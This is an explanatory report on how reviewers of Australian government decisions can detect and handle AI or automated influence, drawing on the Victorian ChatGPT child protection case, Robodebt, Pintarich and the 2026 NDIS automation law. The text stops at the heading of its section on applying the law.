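AI features in ordinary software are easy to overlook because staff may not think of them as AI. In February 2026 the Department of Social Services replaced a vaguer statement with one that named the tools its staff used, including Microsoft Copilot and the transcription service Otter, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Its examples were internal, such as transcripts of parliamentary hearings. If an agency used a similar tool for interviews with clients, one misheard word could turn "I wasn't paid that fortnight" into "I was paid that fortnight". Without the recording, a reviewer could not tell that the software had made the mistake.

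A finding may also be too short to show how officials reached it. Tasmanian officials judged a hotel developer's job estimates "reasonable" after using Copilot, although the state's Treasury had questioned the figures. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on an ABC report of the incident, expresses doubt that Copilot was equipped for such analysis. The officials disclosed that they had used Copilot, but the word "reasonable" alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect it. The same article mentions a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for government that contained errors made by AI. A reviewer should therefore ask how outside experts prepared their reports, as well as how the agency's own staff worked.

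Public chatbots are the hardest to trace because the agency doesn't run them. When Weatherall and colleagues collected agencies' statements, the Department of Finance allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while the trade commission, Austrade, approved only Copilot. A reviewer needs to know which rule applied at the time, but an officer may have used a chatbot despite a ban.

### The ChatGPT report in Victoria

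The best documented Australian case of undisclosed AI use involved a court report, not a decision open to internal review. In 2023 a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report to the Children's Court about the risks to a young child. The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report, and the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing submitted it. About a week later a departmental lawyer, preparing for another hearing, noticed the report's strange language and weak assessment of risk. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes how the department and the regulator responded.

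The report recorded that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. In its most serious error, it later presented the same doll as evidence of good parenting, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also contained American spellings, sentences that made no sense, and language that did not fit the department's guide to writing court reports.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, but denied entering any personal information. Colleagues recalled the worker typing clients' names into it during a demonstration. The passages that appeared to come from ChatGPT also contained many names, and OVIC doubted that someone trying to save time would have removed them all and put them back afterwards. It found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered personal information, including names.

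Neither the department nor the regulator could check this directly. A browsing log records that a staff member visited ChatGPT, but not what they typed or the responses they received. The worker's ChatGPT account would hold that history, but the department had no access to it. The worker had also resigned, which limited the department's inquiries.

The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors had not changed the department's or the court's decisions about the child. The department then examined a year of cases handled by the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees across the department, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, though some of those visits may have been unrelated to casework. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar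 tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. Blocking these tools on the department's network would not stop staff from using them on personal phones.

The lawyer caught the report because its faults were glaring, although the manager had missed them. A fluent summary that left out one payslip would have been much harder to catch. Newer models also make fewer of the clumsy mistakes that the lawyer noticed.

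### The untagged Robodebt files

An agency that keeps no record of its automation also cannot count the people affected. Robodebt was rule-based and involved no AI, but it is the clearest example. Its files did not show which debts came from the scheme. Carney describes how, when the Royal Commission wanted to know how many of these debts had reached the tribunal, people had to go through all the relevant debt files by hand. They looked for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, like the $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights for the woman in the earlier example, because most recipients' real earnings vary.

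The search took a great deal of the department's time and showed that about 400 of the 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, had reached the tribunal. Repeating it for internal reviews was not feasible, so most of the results are missing from the largest test that internal review of automated decisions has had in Australia. Nobody knows how many people asked an ARO to review a Robodebt debt and lost, or how many gave up at that point.

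The investigators could look for a pattern, because averaging produced the same recognisable figures in every case. An AI tool that sometimes omits a payslip would leave no such pattern. If an agency found this fault in its AI summaries but had not recorded which cases used them, it might have to reopen every case from the period or leave some of the errors in place.

Governments have known about this problem for some time. The Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, a 2023 speech by Justice Perry, referred to the lack of any effective means of tracking the use of automated decision-making in government. An internal register of AI systems is an improvement, but a reviewer also needs a record in each case. It should contain:

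- the name and version of the tool, and when the officer used it
- the instructions and documents the officer gave it
- the output before anyone edited it
- anything the officer changed or rejected, and why
- a tag that lets the agency find every case in which staff used the same tool.

Most of this should be automatic, because officers with long queues will forget to fill in a form, and someone who has broken a rule on chatbots has a reason not to fill it in. The tag also has to be specific. It is useless if the agency marks every file "AI used" because Copilot is installed on every computer. Keeping instructions and output means storing more personal information, so the agency needs to restrict who can read it. The agency should keep the record at least until the person can no longer seek review, which may be a long time for a social security debt.

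### How a reviewer can find out

An ARO who suspects undisclosed AI use should first ask the original officer, and do so soon, because people forget and change jobs. The ARO should ask what the officer read before settling on $3,000, whether any software summarised, transcribed, scored, drafted or recommended anything, and how the case came to the officer. Asking only "Did you use AI?" is not enough, because an officer may not count the "summarise" button in a word processor. The answers are evidence, but the Victorian worker's partial admission shows why the ARO should check them where possible.

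System logs, the next source to check, may record which tools the officer opened, when a recommendation appeared and whether anyone changed it. An officer who approved a recommendation one minute after it appeared probably did not read 40 pages in that time, but may have read them earlier. An ARO is unlikely to have direct access to these logs. The AI policy now requires agencies to name an accountable owner for each use of AI on their registers, and that person should be able to obtain the logs.

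The ARO should then establish which version of the model and which settings were in use on the day. Suppliers update their models, so running the woman's payslips through the current version would not show what the officer saw in March. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. A rerun can show that a tool is capable of a particular mistake, but a good result does not prove that the earlier one was good. For rule-based software, the ARO should establish which version of the rules applied.

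The instructions the officer typed can matter as much as the output. "Does she owe anything?" leaves open whether there is a debt, while "Write a letter explaining why she owes $3,000" assumes there is one. If the officer used the agency's own tool, an administrator may be able to retrieve the exchange. If the officer used a public chatbot, the agency will probably have to ask them to open the account and provide a copy.

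Document history may show that several hundred words were pasted at once and then lightly edited. The text could equally be an AI draft, the officer's own notes or a standard letter, so the ARO should ask the officer about the history before drawing a conclusion.

Finally, the ARO should compare the decision with the source evidence, line by line. In the woman's case, this means checking each fortnight's figure against a payslip and looking for statements with no source and documents in the file that the decision never mentions. The ARO should pay particular attention to contradictions like the one between the two descriptions of the doll. An ARO with time for only one of these steps should choose this one, because it can expose a wrong figure whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a spreadsheet or an officer.

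The places to search depend on how the AI might have entered the case.

| Suspected use | Where evidence may survive |
|---|---|
| Summary pasted into a file note | Activity log of the AI tool; earlier versions of the note |
| AI draft edited by an officer | First saved version of the letter; messages in which staff shared the draft |
| Risk score that selected the case | The case selection system, which may be separate from the person's file |
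| AI feature in office software | Records of which features were switched on; the original audio, for a transcript |
| Public chatbot | The officer's own account; browsing logs, for visits only |
| AI used by an outside expert | The expert's working papers; the terms of the contract |

### Whether detection software helps

AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage, usually from statistical patterns in the words, but an ARO needs to know whether AI influenced the decision. A detector could not show that the officer used a risk score, or read an AI summary without copying it. It might also flag a letter in which AI only corrected the grammar after the officer had made the decision.

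AI use is also hard to detect in official writing, because agencies reuse standard paragraphs and officers learn a formal style that can make different people's letters look alike. Pan and colleagues met a related problem when they used GPT-5 to judge whether transparency statements were in plain language. It agreed substantially with a human expert on a sample of ten, but sometimes treated the official names of laws and institutions as unexplained abbreviations. Although they were not trying to detect AI writing, their experience suggests that software can misread the conventions of government prose.

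Even a fairly accurate detector would produce many false alarms if most officers wrote their own letters. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 letters, of which AI wrote 50. The detector catches 80 per cent of the AI letters and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any detector:

- AI letters correctly flagged: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- officers' own letters wrongly flagged: 950 × 0.04 = 38
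- AI letters missed: 50 − 40 = 10.

Nearly half of the 78 flagged letters would be an officer's own work, so a flag would not be proof for an ARO that AI wrote the letter. AI could also have drafted an unflagged letter, particularly if an officer had rewritten the draft.

Before relying on a detector, an agency should measure the detector's error rates on the agency's own letters, because accuracy measured on student essays would be a poor substitute. Decision letters from 2021 are a good sample of human writing because they predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Almost any flag among them would be a false alarm. The agency should also test the detector on letters that staff have drafted with current AI tools and then edited for this purpose, and repeat the test as the tools change.

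A detector's result could at most justify asking the officer questions. It should not count as a finding against the officer or a reason to change the debt. In the Victorian case, OVIC based its finding on the faults in the report and the worker's admission, and did not cite a detector score.

### When the answer stays unknown

If the officer has left, the logs have expired and the document history shows nothing useful, the ARO should record the answer as "unknown". Recording "no AI used" would treat a lack of evidence as a finding and make the agency's figures on AI look better than they are.

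The review can still go ahead, because the ARO has to decide the case afresh. The safest course is to work from the original documents and give no weight to a summary, score or draft that nobody can explain. A suspicion about AI is no reason to cancel the woman's $3,000 debt if the payslips show that she owes it. If they don't, the debt should not stand, and she does not need to prove what caused the mistake.

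A fresh review will not resolve every case. If the only record of what the applicant told an officer by phone is a transcript that software may have produced, the ARO should ask her what she said and look for bank records that support either version. If a risk score may be picking out some groups unfairly, the ARO should refer the concern to whoever is responsible for the system. Several reviews that record AI influence as "unknown" for the same team or tool would justify a wider check, even if each decision turned out to be correct.

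The woman should also hear about the uncertainty. The ARO's letter could explain it in a few sentences:

> I could not find out whether AI was used to decide your debt. The officer who made the decision does not remember, and I checked the records we still have, but the system logs for that month no longer exist. I worked out your earnings for each fortnight from your payslips and bank statements, without relying on the officer's summary of your income. I have enclosed my figures.

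She could then check the figures herself, and would know which question remained open if she took the case further.

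## Checking that there is a decision to review and a power to make it

An authorised review officer (ARO) may know what an AI system did in a case without knowing what the agency decided. The woman with the $3,000 debt might have three letters: one asking her to confirm her earnings, one telling her that Services Australia overpaid her, and one demanding the money. The first doesn't contain a decision. The ARO therefore starts by establishing what the agency decided, who or what decided it, and which provision gave the power to decide it.

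The review depends on what was decided, who or what decided it, and under which provision. A decision that she owes $3,000 depends on her earnings, while a decision to take $50 from each future payment depends on what she can afford. If an officer made the decision, the ARO needs to find a delegation that covered that officer on that day. If a program made it, the ARO needs to find a law that lets programs decide and the agency's arrangement for using this one. The provision the decision was made under contains the legal test and determines whether she has a right of review.

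### The tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich

An official letter can look like a decision when nobody has made one. The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved software that filled in template letters, not AI.

Joseph Pintarich had lodged several tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, made up of roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to remit (cancel) the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to Pintarich by phone. According to the officer's note, Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered whether to remit the interest. Pintarich remembered the officer telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

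The officer entered some details into a system that generated letters, and did not read the letter before it went out. In the letter, dated 8 December 2014, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. The office then told his accountant that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused to remit most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90.

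After further requests, the office remitted part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set that decision aside. He argued that the office had already used its remission power in December 2014 and could not use it again. The case therefore depended on whether the letter recorded a decision.

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, offered to settle both the tax and the interest for the lump sum, but Pintarich lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the trial judge had also looked for a process of deliberation, assessment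 or analysis and found none.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets back a typed version with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. An agency could not disown that letter because the officer had meant something else. Kerr also thought it artificial for the tax office to disown one part of its letter while accepting that the rest recorded its decision on the payment arrangement.

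The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted this, because agencies increasingly rely on automation and the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) identifies the same gap, noting that the majority's test assumes human thought, while many automated decisions involve little or none. Kerr's approach fits modern administration better, but it is not the law. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal on 17 October 2018 because it saw insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018, in an article critical of the result).

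The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer-generated letters and the law* (2019) warns that a generous computer-generated letter may not record a decision by the agency. The Pintarich ruling does not make every template letter unreliable, since an officer can reach a decision and then use a template to communicate it. But before borrowing money because of a letter, it is worth asking the agency to confirm who made the decision and when. Later correspondence can also be a warning. The tax office sent Pintarich three more statements before he paid, all showing that interest was still growing, and later relied on them to argue that he should have known.

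Someone who has relied on such a letter can still ask the agency to make the decision it never made, and can give that reliance as a reason to decide in their favour. This partly worked for Pintarich. When the office granted him a partial remission in 2016, it gave the misleading letter and his borrowing as reasons. On appeal, he also tried to argue that the letter bound the office as a contract, or that it would be unfair to let the office go back on it. The court refused to hear those arguments because he raised them too late, so it did not decide whether they could help someone else.

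### When a program's output counts as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid the problem in Pintarich's case by passing a law that treats a program's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. If a program raised the woman's debt under such an arrangement, she has a decision to challenge, even if no person thought about her case. The provision on remitting interest in Pintarich's case did not mention computers.

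Section 6A makes the Secretary responsible for a program's decision, but does not guarantee that the decision is right. If a program misreads a payslip, the mistake counts as the Secretary's, and the ARO can correct it. The section also does not make up for missing evidence. Carney explains that the Robodebt decisions, which were produced by arithmetic rather than AI, were legally irrational because they lacked evidence.

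The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the Commonwealth's bills. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated in March, a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The law should also make a named office-holder, usually a senior one, ultimately responsible for the result. Agencies should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that would automate discretion or judgment, and further considerations apply if the system uses AI.

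The guidance is advice to agencies, not law, so an ARO could not set a debt aside just because an agency had not followed it. But it gives the ARO good grounds to ask the agency which provision allowed its program to make the decision.

OPC's requirement applies when a system makes the decision, not when it only recommends one or summarises the evidence. An agency without authority for automated decisions could have an officer approve each recommendation. But if the officer approves hundreds a day without opening a file, the system is arguably making the decisions without authority.

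### What internal review can cure

Suppose a system sent the woman the letter about the $3,000, no officer had concluded that she owed it, and no law made the system's output the Secretary's decision. On the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, there is probably **no decision**. If so, an internal reviewer cannot fix the problem by upholding the letter. The agency should stop collecting the money and have a delegate decide whether she owes it. The delegate should preferably not be the ARO, because the woman would then lose a level of review.

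An official makes a **decision without power** when they decide something they had no legal authority to decide. The main case is *Collector of Customs (NSW) v Brian Lawlor Automotive Pty Ltd*, which the Full Federal Court decided in 1979. A customs official had revoked a company's warehouse licence, and the tribunal set the revocation aside because the official had no power to make it. The court held that the tribunal could review a decision that an official had in fact made, even if it had no legal effect, and rejected the government's argument to the contrary. Otherwise, people affected by the most clearly unlawful decisions would have had no access to the tribunal.

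The Brian Lawlor principle concerned a tribunal, but the same reasoning should apply where an Act gives a right to internal review of a "decision". The ARO's options then depend on which power was missing. If the officer's delegation had expired but the Act allows the Secretary to raise the debt, an ARO with a valid delegation can make the decision properly. If the Act gives nobody that power, the ARO can only set the debt aside. The ARO should check the delegation itself and not rely on a policy manual. The officer in Pintarich's case believed he could not remit more than $75,000, because an internal policy set that limit, but his legal authority had no limit.

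It is less clear what happens when a program without authority raises a debt. *Brian Lawlor* protects a person when someone has in fact made a decision, but the majority in *Pintarich* might hold that nobody had. Justice Kerr would have distinguished between an agency's apparent decision, which people can challenge, and something nobody would take seriously, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher. If Services Australia has demanded $3,000 from the woman and started collecting it, the ARO should accept her application, because the agency can hardly collect a debt and then deny that it exists when she objects.

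An officer with a valid delegation may also have **adopted an output without considering the case themselves**. Choosing to approve the recommendation is probably still a decision, but it may be unlawful, because courts require decision makers to engage in an "active intellectual process" with the matters they must consider. In *Carrascalao*, a 2017 case that did not involve automation, the Full Federal Court found that 43 minutes was not enough time for a minister to consider cancelling two men's visas. Huggins treats it as an open question whether an official who relies on an automated system without such thought has failed to consider what the law requires.

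Internal review can cure this fault if the ARO reads the payslips and works out the debt, because the ARO then does the thinking that was missing. An ARO who approves the same recommendation without reading the payslips repeats the fault.

Agencies do not always have to wait for a review. Justice Kerr noted that, after the High Court's 2002 decision in *Bhardwaj*, a decision maker can sometimes treat an invalid decision as no decision and make it again. The tax office chose not to rely on this in Pintarich's case. If Services Australia remade its decision about the woman's debt in this way, it should send her the new decision with reasons and review rights, rather than just change the figure on her account.

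### Final decisions withheld under Robodebt

People can also lose access to review because officials do not give them a final decision. The Royal Commission and parliamentary committees heard that some people with Robodebt debts asked for a formal review and got an informal reassessment instead. A reassessment could change the amount of the debt, but it did not produce a decision by an ARO. Without that decision, applicants could not take the debt, or the averaging behind it, to the tribunal, whatever the officials intended. The evidence does not establish how often this happened or whether every official involved meant to avoid scrutiny.

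The agency could also remove a debt that someone had challenged. After Madeleine Masterton took hers to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, which removed the basis for her challenge to averaging. The orders that helped end the scheme came from a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

To avoid the same problem, the woman with the $3,000 debt should ask the agency in writing for a formal review by an authorised review officer. She should also ask on what date it made the decision and under which provision. If the agency replies that it has not made a final decision, she can ask it to confirm that she does not have to pay anything yet.

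A law can also prevent this problem by treating a failure to decide as a refusal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a new rule that treats a request for a plan reassessment as refused if the NDIA has not decided it within 90 days. The participant can then seek review of the refusal.

### The 2026 disability insurance law

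The same legislation gives the NDIA a broad new power to automate decisions. The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). It is now Act No. 66 of 2026, and its automation provisions started on 27 August.

The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that section 59B lets the NDIA's chief executive arrange in writing for computer programs to take administrative action under certain provisions of the NDIS Act. The programs may exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. The provisions cover the contents of older-style plans, the payment of claims and maximum prices. The Minister can add others through an instrument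 that Parliament can disallow.

Before a program can exercise discretion or judgment, the chief executive must make a "standard operating procedure instrument", which works like a decision tree. The chief executive lists circumstances that a program can identify objectively and sets the outcome that always follows from them. Any case that doesn't fit goes to a person. For example, a rule-based program that doesn't use AI could approve a claim for assistive technology if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the participant's plan.

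Section 59B also avoids the problem in Pintarich's case, because it treats the program's action as the chief executive's "for all purposes". But NDIS law bars people from reviewing decisions they helped to make, so the new law allows the chief executive to review these automated decisions even though they count as the chief executive's own. It
keeps existing rights to merits review but does not add a right to review automated actions that had none.

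The chief executive can separately replace a program's result that is not correct or preferable, and can backdate the new result to the day of the original. Participants who think a program used the wrong data can complain to the NDIA, which may lead to a replacement. But a complaint is not a request for internal review, so if the decision is reviewable, they should also request a review within the three-month limit.

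Participants should find it easier to learn about this automation than the woman with the social security debt would. If the law already requires notice of an action, that notice must now disclose that a program took it. An amendment described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) also requires the chief executive to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start.

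The government's main practical argument is that the NDIA processes more than 660,000 claims a day and could not do so by hand. The government also argues that programs will group supports more consistently, that people will still handle cases needing subjective judgment, and that the chief executive remains responsible. The volume of claims is a strong reason to automate checks of whether a claim exceeds a plan's budget, but a weaker reason to automate discretionary decisions about what goes into a plan.

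Computers were already processing many of these claims before the law changed, and the government described the new provisions as giving express authority from their start date. If a program rejected a claim on its own before 27 August 2026, a reviewer may therefore have to check whether the law at the time allowed this.

The most detailed criticism came from Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission on the original bill from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed programs to make discretionary decisions. In their imaginary example, a program can look up a name if a benefit goes to every citizen on a database, but if the benefit is for citizens at risk of poverty, someone has to judge each person's circumstances. A program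 with fixed categories will miss unusual circumstances.

Brennan and colleagues wanted the law to prohibit automated discretion except where it clearly benefits the person. They pointed out that every example in the government's original explanation involved rejecting a claim. The revised explanation includes the approval of assistive technology. They also objected that Parliament cannot disallow the standard operating procedures, and that only the chief executive can replace a program's result, which could create a long queue. They feared that the ban on reviewing one's own decisions would also restrict internal review, but the exception for the chief executive addresses much of that concern.

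In a related argument published in June, UTS (2026) said the law should not leave the Minister or chief executive of the day to decide when and how to automate. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) went further and proposed an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making, but Parliament kept the power to use it.

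The decision tree limits what a program can do, and the risk is small when the only automatic outcome is approval. Automatic refusals are harder to defend. Discretion exists partly for people who meet every ordinary condition for refusal but have a good reason to be approved. The procedure would not send such a person's case to a human, because it fits the listed circumstances. OPC warns in its guidance that a system may apply predetermined criteria inflexibly to decisions that depend on individual merits.

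For that participant, internal review may be the first time anyone exercises the discretion. The reviewer should check that the NDIA had a written arrangement and a procedure covering the decision on the day it was made, and then consider the participant's own circumstances. Confirming that the program followed its decision tree would show only that it worked as designed.

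## Carrying out the review

After identifying the decision and the power to make it, an authorised review officer (ARO) has to decide the case again. The agency chooses the reviewer, who then defines the question, hears from the person, goes back to the source evidence, finds the facts, applies the law, exercises any discretion, decides, and gives reasons.

An invented case shows how these steps work. A fruit picker earned $26,000 in one year, all during ten fortnights of harvest. In the other 16 fortnights he received JobSeeker Payment and truthfully reported earning nothing. An AI tool read his records, listed his annual income as $26,000 and recommended raising a debt of $6,800 against him. An officer accepted the recommendation, and the fruit picker has asked for a formal review.

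### What the existing guidance covers

The steps that AROs follow are not public. Services Australia's *Reviews by an Authorised Review Officer (ARO)* contains only a notice that the guideline may be exempt from release under freedom of information law, with an address for requesting a copy.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) is a guide for agencies that covers both rule-based systems and machine learning. It has detailed advice on records and reasons, but only three short paragraphs on review. Where legislation gives no right of review, the Ombudsman advises agencies to offer internal review by "a staff member", but does not specify that person's rank or how they should carry out the review.

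The Administrative Review Council gave fuller advice on internal review in a report that reached Parliament in March 2001. The report included a best practice guide, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Administrative Review Council publications*. The department still regards the Council's older best practice guides as good policy, but warns that they do not reflect later changes in the law. Minogue, then the Council's executive officer, explained its main recommendations in *Internal Review of Administrative Decisions* (2001).

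Neither body sets out a procedure for reviewing a decision that AI influenced. The last column of the table therefore applies the general principles of merits review to AI.

| Step | Council's advice, from Minogue | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the reviewer | Another officer, usually more senior, from outside the first officer's team | "A staff member" | Someone who did not buy, build or set up the tool |
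| Define the question | Whether the decision is correct or preferable on the material now available | Not covered | Whether the tool answered the question in the Act |
| Hear the person | Try to contact every applicant | Consider letting people dispute data from outside sources | Tell the person what the tool produced |
| Return to source evidence | Consider new evidence | Keep a full record of how the system reached its result | Read the documents behind the output |
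| Find the facts | Reconsider them | Weigh the evidence on each important fact | Treat the output as a claim to test |
| Apply the law | Reconsider it, along with policy | Use the test in the legislation | Do the calculation by hand where possible |
| Exercise discretion and decide | Use the original decision maker's powers | Record the reasoning | Do not start from the recommended outcome |
| Give reasons | Help the person understand the result | Detailed list of contents | State what the AI did and how much it counted |

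### Choosing the reviewer

A senior reviewer is more likely to hold a delegation that covers the whole decision, and a technical team is more likely to respond when a senior officer asks for its logs. Senior officers also tend to have more experience. For example, someone who has dealt with many seasonal workers would question why a fruit picker seemed to earn the same amount every fortnight of the year.

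A reviewer's higher rank creates distance from the officer who made the first decision only if the two don't work together. The Council recommended against using that officer's day-to-day supervisor, who may find it hard to overturn the decision of someone they have to support and motivate. It suggested placing reviewers in separate teams and locations, under different managers, and paying their salaries from a different part of the agency.

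Some people the Council consulted disagreed. Minogue quotes a manager who said of reviewers, "I don't think they need to be very independent at all". This manager's reviewers worked beside the original decision makers for part of the week and could see what training those decision makers needed. The Council tried to keep some of that benefit by letting reviewers give feedback and ask the original decision maker to clarify a decision, as long as the reviewers did not become supervisors.

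Senior officers do not necessarily have technical knowledge. An officer with 20 years' experience of income tests may not know that an AI summary can leave out a payslip and still read well.

It also does not make the reviewer independent of the agency's policies. The Council saw a risk that reviewers would absorb the agency's culture and change few decisions. A senior Centrelink officer told the Council that AROs in a central office had been close to the legal branch and tended to approach a review by asking how to defend the decision. Minogue called this an anecdote, not evidence, but recognised the pattern from working as a government legal adviser.

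Carney notes that the tribunal, which reviews decisions from outside the agency, also applies government policy unless there are strong reasons not to in the individual case. But a policy cannot make an unlawful calculation lawful. Under Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, income averaging was the agency's own method, so a senior officer who followed instructions would have repeated the unlawful calculation.

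For a case involving AI, the agency should choose a senior officer from another team who had no part in buying, building or setting up the tool. An executive who promised that the tool would save money is a poor choice, however senior. The reviewer also needs time, because an authorised review officer (ARO) with a long queue can approve a figure much faster than they can read ten payslips. The Administrative Review Council recommended workloads that let reviewers examine each case rigorously, and it reports that Services Australia aims to finish at least 70 per cent of formal reviews within 49 days.

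### When to bring in a technical specialist

A senior officer can resolve the fruit picker's case alone, because the payslips show when he earned his money, regardless of what the tool did with them. A specialist could explain why the tool recommended a debt, which would help the agency fix the tool, but the fruit picker shouldn't have to wait for that explanation.

Other cases are harder to decide without technical help. Suppose a face-matching system reports that an applicant is not the person in a stored photograph. The ARO can look at both pictures and ask for other identity documents, but probably doesn't know how often the system wrongly rejects photographs of that quality. Or suppose the tool had reported $26,000 when the fruit picker's records totalled $18,000. A specialist might discover that the tool had merged his records with those of someone with a similar name.

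The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide recommends that lawyers, policy staff, service managers and technical experts work together when an agency designs an automated system, but it does not extend this advice to individual reviews. The Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to have someone who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about an AI system's actions. That person could also help an ARO, preferably well before a case reaches court.

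A specialist who helped build the tool may defend it, and an ARO who used to defer to the tool may now defer to the specialist. The ARO should ask the specialist factual questions in writing, such as "Did the tool receive the dates on the payslips?", and keep the answers on the file. The ARO should decide whether the fruit picker owes the money. If a specialist's answer counts against the fruit picker, he should see it and have a chance to respond before the ARO decides.

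A senior authorised review officer (ARO) should probably carry out the review, usually alone but with the option of calling on a specialist from outside the AI tool's team. The agency should require specialist help when a decision depends on an AI output that the ARO can't check against ordinary evidence.

### Defining the question and hearing the person

An ARO has to find the correct or preferable decision. Checking whether the tool calculated the debt correctly is not enough, because the tool may have accurately calculated the wrong thing.

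For the fruit picker, the legal question is whether the agency overpaid him in any of the 16 fortnights when he received JobSeeker Payment, which depends on how much he earned in each one. The AI tool accurately reported his earnings for the year, but that figure doesn't show whether he has a debt. Writing down the legal question before opening the tool's output should make this kind of mismatch easier to notice.

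The ARO should then talk to the applicant. The Council recommended that reviewers try to contact every applicant, and most of the reviewers in its study already did so, usually to ask for more information. Some said their explanation was often the first the applicant had received. But AROs are not currently obliged to engage with applicants, according to National Legal Aid (2025), the national body for legal aid commissions.

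The ARO should ask the fruit picker which weeks he worked, because he will then explain that he only worked during the harvest. If the ARO instead asks whether he earned $26,000, he will say yes, and his answer will seem to confirm the debt. The ARO should also tell him what the AI tool reported, so that he can point out what it missed.

People can get a formal review without providing new information. Services Australia tells its staff to ask people to send any they have as soon as they can, preferably within seven days. Someone who picked fruit on four farms, for example, may need longer to collect their payslips, and the authorised review officer (ARO) should give them more time or get the records from the farms.

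The ARO should also be careful if the fruit picker offers to withdraw his application. A person can do this by phone, and the law then treats the application as never made, according to the Department of Social Services' *Review of social security decisions & the appeals system*. If he withdrew because the ARO's explanation sounded convincing, he would have no ARO decision to take to the tribunal.

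### Checking the arithmetic or checking the payslips

Under a simplified version of the income test, the fruit picker's payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $150 in a fortnight. An ARO who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with the recommended debt:

- $26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $1,000 a fortnight
- ($1,000 − $150) × 0.50 = a reduction of $425 a fortnight
- $425 × 16 benefit fortnights = $6,800.

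The ARO might run the tool again, get the same result and uphold the debt in good faith. But the matching result shows only that the debt follows from the assumption that he earned $1,000 in every fortnight, not that the assumption is correct.

An ARO who checks the payslips will find that he earned all the money in the ten fortnights when he was not receiving JobSeeker Payment:

| | Averaged income | Payslips |
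|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 10 harvest fortnights | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| Earnings in each of the 16 benefit fortnights | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Reduction in each benefit fortnight | $425 | $0 |
| Debt | $6,800 | $0 |

Both methods give the same annual total, so comparing the total with his tax record would not reveal the mistake. The agency made the same error under Robodebt without using AI. An AI tool could repeat it if instructed to treat annual income as evidence of what someone earned in each fortnight.

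The design of a form can also cause this kind of error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that narrow questions or fields can lead an agency to decide without enough information and without realising it. If the tool's output has one box for annual income, it can't show that the fruit picker earned everything in ten fortnights. An ARO should therefore check whether the recorded information is accurate and ask what information the tool had no way to record.

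The reviewer can still use the annual total to check that the payslips are complete. Ten payslips of $2,600 account for the whole $26,000, leaving no income that he could have earned while on JobSeeker Payment. The reviewer should take the total from the tax or payroll record itself, in case the tool misread it.

Suppose instead that the payslips added up to $25,200, leaving $800 unexplained. If he earned it all in one benefit fortnight, he would owe ($800 − $150) × 0.50 = $325. If he earned $50 in each of the 16 benefit fortnights, he would owe nothing, because he would have been below $150 each time. He would also owe nothing if a farm had paid him the $800 for harvest work in one of the other ten fortnights. The ARO would need a bank statement or payroll record to find out which happened.

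If no such evidence exists, the ARO should not choose the explanation that produces a debt. The agency has to show that the fruit picker owes the money, and an AI tool's confidence in its answer doesn't change that.

### Applying the law and making the decision

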